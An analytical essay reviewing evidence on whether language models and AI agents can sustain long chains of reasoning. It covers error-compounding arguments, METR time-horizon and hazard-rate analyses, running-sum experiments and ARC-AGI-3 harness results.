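Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, uses this argument against language models in a 2024 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. He says each new token has some chance of taking the model outside the set of reasonable answers, so the chance of a sensible answer falls exponentially with the answer's length. He admits that this treats the errors as independent, which he calls "a very strong assumption". He was still calling such models "doomed"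 in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar*.

*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* (2024) reports an argument by two AI researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, that draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same arithmetic. A model that fails at 5% of steps will complete a task that needs 15 correct steps only about 46% of the time (0.95^15). If this is why models do badly at planning, they don't lack the ability to reason, and more reliable models will succeed.

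Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, points out that the formula p^n assumes the chance of an error is the same at every step, errors are independent, and the system never recovers from one. The last assumption matters most here. Mathematicians often make mistakes in long proofs and still finish the proofs by going back and fixing them.

An imperfect checker can make long reasoning much more reliable. Suppose a model gets 99% of its steps right, and a checker catches 90% of the mistakes so that the model can retry those steps. If the checker never rejects a correct step, about one accepted step in a thousand is wrong, and the chance of getting 100 steps in a row right rises from 37% to 90%. The chance of getting 10,000 in a row right is still only about 1 in 24,000.

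If the system can also go back and fix mistakes that it missed earlier, its chance of success need not keep falling. Miranda suggests modelling a system that moves between being on course and off course. Suppose, for example, that it has a 1% chance of straying at each step and, once it has strayed, a 20% chance of recovering at each step. After the first few dozen steps, the probability that it is on course settles at 0.20/(0.01 + 0.20), or about 95%, however many more steps it takes.

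LeCun's argument is therefore sound for a system that never corrects itself, but the formula alone doesn't show that real systems never do. Miranda proposes testing this on models that work with a mathematical proof checker such as Lean, but reports no results. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) points out that choosing the most common of several answers from a model makes its reasoning more accurate. That would be surprising if long answers nearly always went wrong. Voting also removed nearly all the mistakes in the million-move solution to the Tower of Hanoi.

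### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same formula to calculate how many steps a system can take before its chance of success falls to s:

n = ln s / ln p

A system that gets 99% of its steps right has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error, and one that gets 99.9% right has the same chance of completing about 693. An improvement that looks tiny on a short test can therefore let a system complete ten times as many steps.

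Sinha and colleagues tested how long models can carry out a task without a mistake when given a plan and all the information they need. Each model received a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. The model saw one more word each turn, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first turn right nearly every time. But when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best model, Qwen3 32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

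The models also became less accurate as the task went on, which p^n does not predict. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of the conversation so that a chosen proportion of the model's earlier answers were wrong, then checked only whether the model made the next update correctly. The more errors the record contained, the worse the models did on turn 100. Even models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were nearly perfect after a record without errors, did worse when it contained some. This may be because language models learn to continue a text plausibly, and a text full of errors is likely to continue with more errors.

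This is worse than LeCun's argument assumes, since each mistake makes the next one more likely. But when Qwen3 models reasoned before answering, their accuracy on turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for the right answer instead of a plausible continuation. They may also have been less influenced by old mistakes because their written reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. If so, they avoided being misled by mistakes without necessarily noticing them, which is different from repairing them. Asking ordinary models to check their own answers did not fully prevent earlier mistakes from leading to new ones.

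Sinha and colleagues also gave models many words at once and measured the longest list each could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Ordinary models that answered immediately managed at most six words. Among reasoning models, GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one mistake in every 9,750 steps.

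These models date from 2025, and newer ones may last longer. As Sinha and colleagues acknowledge, a long sum can in theory be done in parallel, so the task doesn't have great serial depth. The model also doesn't have to decide what to do next. The results are good evidence that a model can reliably follow a long procedure that somebody else has planned, but little evidence about whether it could plan one.

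They also suggest that failing at a long task is weak evidence that a model can't reason. Raju and Netrapalli (2026) reach a similar conclusion about arithmetic and other repetitive tasks in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*. They argue that small errors in how a model attends to earlier tokens add up until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong answer. Their formula has only two adjustable numbers, which roughly represent the amount of noise and the number of plausible wrong tokens. It predicted the accuracy of three models well on a variety of tasks, though not all.

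### The risk of failure over a long task

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, has collected data on more realistic tasks. Its original set contained 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord showed that a simple model fits the results fairly well. In this model, a task's length is the time it takes a skilled person, and an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of that time. Each agent therefore has a half-life, like a radioactive atom. If it succeeds at half of one-hour tasks, it will succeed at a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

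The model predicts that an agent's time horizon for 80% success will be about a third of its horizon for 50% success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so its predicted 80% horizon was 19 minutes, compared with the 15 minutes METR measured. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that all have to succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

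People did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. They succeeded at about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded at about 0.4% of tasks eight times as long (0.5^8), but they succeeded at more than 20% of these 12-hour tasks. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting their mistakes, though he warned that combining results from people of different abilities could produce the same pattern.

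Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a formula that allows the risk of failure to change during a task. If h is the length of task at which an agent succeeds half the time, its chance of success on a task of length t is

2^(−(t/h)^k)

The risk stays constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is less than 1. Hamilton estimated that k was about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models. For a person and two agents who all succeed at half of one-hour tasks, the formula gives these chances of success:

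| Value of k | 6-minute task | 1-hour task | 8-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant risk) | 93% | 50% | 0.4% |
| 0.6 (some leading AI models) | 84% | 50% | 9% |
| 0.37 (people) | 74% | 50% | 22% |

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord accepted Hamilton's analysis and gave up his hypothesis that agents fail at a constant rate. If agents that get through the early part of a task are then less likely to fail, they may be overcoming their mistakes. But Hamilton cautions that METR's usual curve fits the data about as well as a model with a declining failure rate, and that the two give very different predictions for very short and very long tasks.

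The falling risk may also come from a mix of safer and riskier tasks, rather than from agents recovering from errors. Suppose that half of all tasks carry a 50% chance of failure per hour and the other half a 5% chance, and that the risk never changes within a task. In the first hour, 27.5% of attempts will fail. By the fifth hour, nearly all the surviving attempts will be on the safer tasks, so only about 8% of the survivors will fail in that hour.

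*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that curves like METR's can't rule out a risk of failure that rises within every task, however precise the data. Running an agent on the same task more than once gives more information. If the risk is constant, the chance that two runs both succeed should equal the chance that one run succeeds on a task twice as long, because the total exposure to risk is the same. The equivalent single task is more than twice as long if the risk falls during a task, and less than twice as long if it rises.

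Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs and found no clear evidence that the risk falls for any model. In METR's earlier data release, the results for all five leading models counted against a constant or falling risk. In the newer release, the same was true of nine out of ten leading models, but of none when Zhao used only tasks that people had actually been timed on. The results also depend on assumptions that researchers can't verify from the data, such as that separate runs are independent. Even if the risk does rise, this could be because longer tasks are harder for AI in ways that human working time doesn't capture. Researchers therefore can't determine from METR's data whether agents recover from their mistakes or accumulate them. To find out, they would need to watch agents do the same task at several lengths.

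### Generating thoughts and judging them

Recovering from a mistake requires recognising it. *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3* (2025) presents a theory that human thinking has two parts, one that generates thoughts, mostly unconsciously, and one that consciously judges them. It argues that language models have only the generator, and that they resemble a clever, knowledgeable person who says the first thing that comes to mind. Constantin had described GPT-2 in much the same way.

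The author illustrates this with a puzzle. Seven cards lie in a circle, each with a number on it. Four cards in a row each have two neighbours whose numbers match, while the other three each have neighbours whose numbers differ. What could the numbers be? Making them all zero fails because all seven cards then have matching neighbours. Alternating zeros and ones gets closer, and changing the last card to a 2 gives a solution: 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2. In April 2023 GPT-4 guessed immediately and got it wrong. After an update that June, it wrote out its reasoning and occasionally succeeded. DeepSeek's R1 solved it, and the author describes DeepSeek's models and OpenAI's o3 as repeatedly checking their conclusions and starting again.

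The author accepted that a generator can in principle do all of this by reading its own output, but expected progress to be slow. Using a rough and admittedly invented scale, the author estimated that the best models of early 2025 could manage about four consecutive steps and that artificial general intelligence would need vastly more. In the comments, the author predicted that models would gain perhaps one more reliable step every so many months. A commenter instead expected the length of tasks that models could complete to double every four to six months.

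So far the commenter's forecast has been much more accurate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives GPT-5, released in August 2025, a 50% time horizon of 214 minutes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March. A year earlier, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was about an hour. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) lowered the January figures for recent models by up to 20%, which is far too little to make the growth linear.

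The author could reply that METR's tasks called for reasoning that is easy to check. The author distinguishes this from reasoning that is hard to check, such as deciding which research problem is worth working on, and from inventing new concepts. Ord notes that a computer could score every task in METR's original set. A model may therefore get much better at METR's tasks without getting much better at judging ideas that are hard to test. The author's larger prediction, that artificial general intelligence is probably more than ten years away, can't be tested yet.

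The theory seems right that long reasoning requires some way to judge thoughts. Checking steps and going back are an important part of how reasoning models solve problems that earlier models got wrong. But the judging doesn't have to be done by a separate part. A reasoning model uses the same network to generate a step and to criticise it, and nobody has shown that this must fail once a problem is long enough. The premise depends on a system's ability to detect when its reasoning has strayed, whatever its design.

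### What agents do without help

METR's measurements have nearly reached the limit of what its current tasks can measure. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR calls time horizons above 16 hours unreliable for this reason. The measurements can show that the best agents often complete tasks that take a person a day or more of work, but not how much longer the tasks could get before those agents failed.

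Time-horizon measurements also don't distinguish a long train of thought from a long list of unrelated tasks. If an agent has a 50% chance of doing Monday's work and the same chance of doing Tuesday's, it has a 25% chance of doing both, even if nothing on Tuesday depends on Monday. So a longer time horizon may mean that an agent can build longer arguments, or only that it makes fewer careless mistakes. The tasks also come with a goal that someone else has chosen.

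ARC-AGI-3, from ARC Prize, is a better test of self-direction because it puts a system into unfamiliar games without instructions. The system has to work out what the goal is as well as how to reach it. People can solve all the games. The best AI score was about 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July.

In September the ARC Prize Foundation reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the benchmark's games. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing context, the information available to the model at each point. ARC Prize uses the lower score to compare models from different companies.

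Both scores came out on the same day, so the difference reflects the software around the model, not a newer model. Keeping a long task on course seems to depend heavily on managing what the model sees. It seems fair to credit the whole system with the higher score if the software only stores and organises what the model has learned, like a notebook, but less fair if it also guides the model towards the next step, like a tutor. Neither score measures how many dependent steps the games require, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is generally intelligent.

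Agents still often need human help on long practical tasks. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct its work and still set OpenAI's research priorities. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) that more than half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed human intervention.

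This is good evidence that completing a long task is different from completing it alone. It is less clear how much self-direction the agents lacked, because the overall figure doesn't separate minor help, such as approving a request for more computing power, from major help, such as noticing that the agent has spent three hours on the wrong problem.

Current systems are therefore best at following a train of thought that someone else has laid out, as GPT-5 did when it added up more than 2,000 numbers. They are getting better at steering their own reasoning, but unevenly. There is much less evidence about whether they can start a worthwhile train of thought, because a person sets the task in nearly every test. Self-direction, as defined here, doesn't require a system to choose its own problems, so an agent that waits for instructions could still satisfy the premise.

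### Broad ability and reliability

Broad ability and reliability on long tasks have risen together. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a time horizon of about three and a half minutes and scored 27% on Hendrycks and colleagues' measure of general intelligence. GPT-5 had a time horizon about 60 times as long and scored 57%. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 also improved rapidly while time horizons were growing.

One would expect both scores to rise between GPT-4 and GPT-5 whether or not general intelligence required extended thought. Over that period, developers used more computing power, improved their data and trained models to reason, and any of these changes could have raised both scores. The measures also overlap. Hendrycks and colleagues' test includes planning and working memory, which help with long tasks, and a model with broader knowledge will make fewer mistakes in each part of a software project.

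Reliability might be a result of broad ability rather than a requirement for it. Sinha and colleagues found that larger models could keep a running total for longer than smaller ones, although nearly all the models could do a single addition and the task needed no extra knowledge. Pachocki reports that OpenAI's models have become much smarter even when they don't reason in words, which suggests that at least some of the recent gain in ability did not depend on longer written trains of thought.
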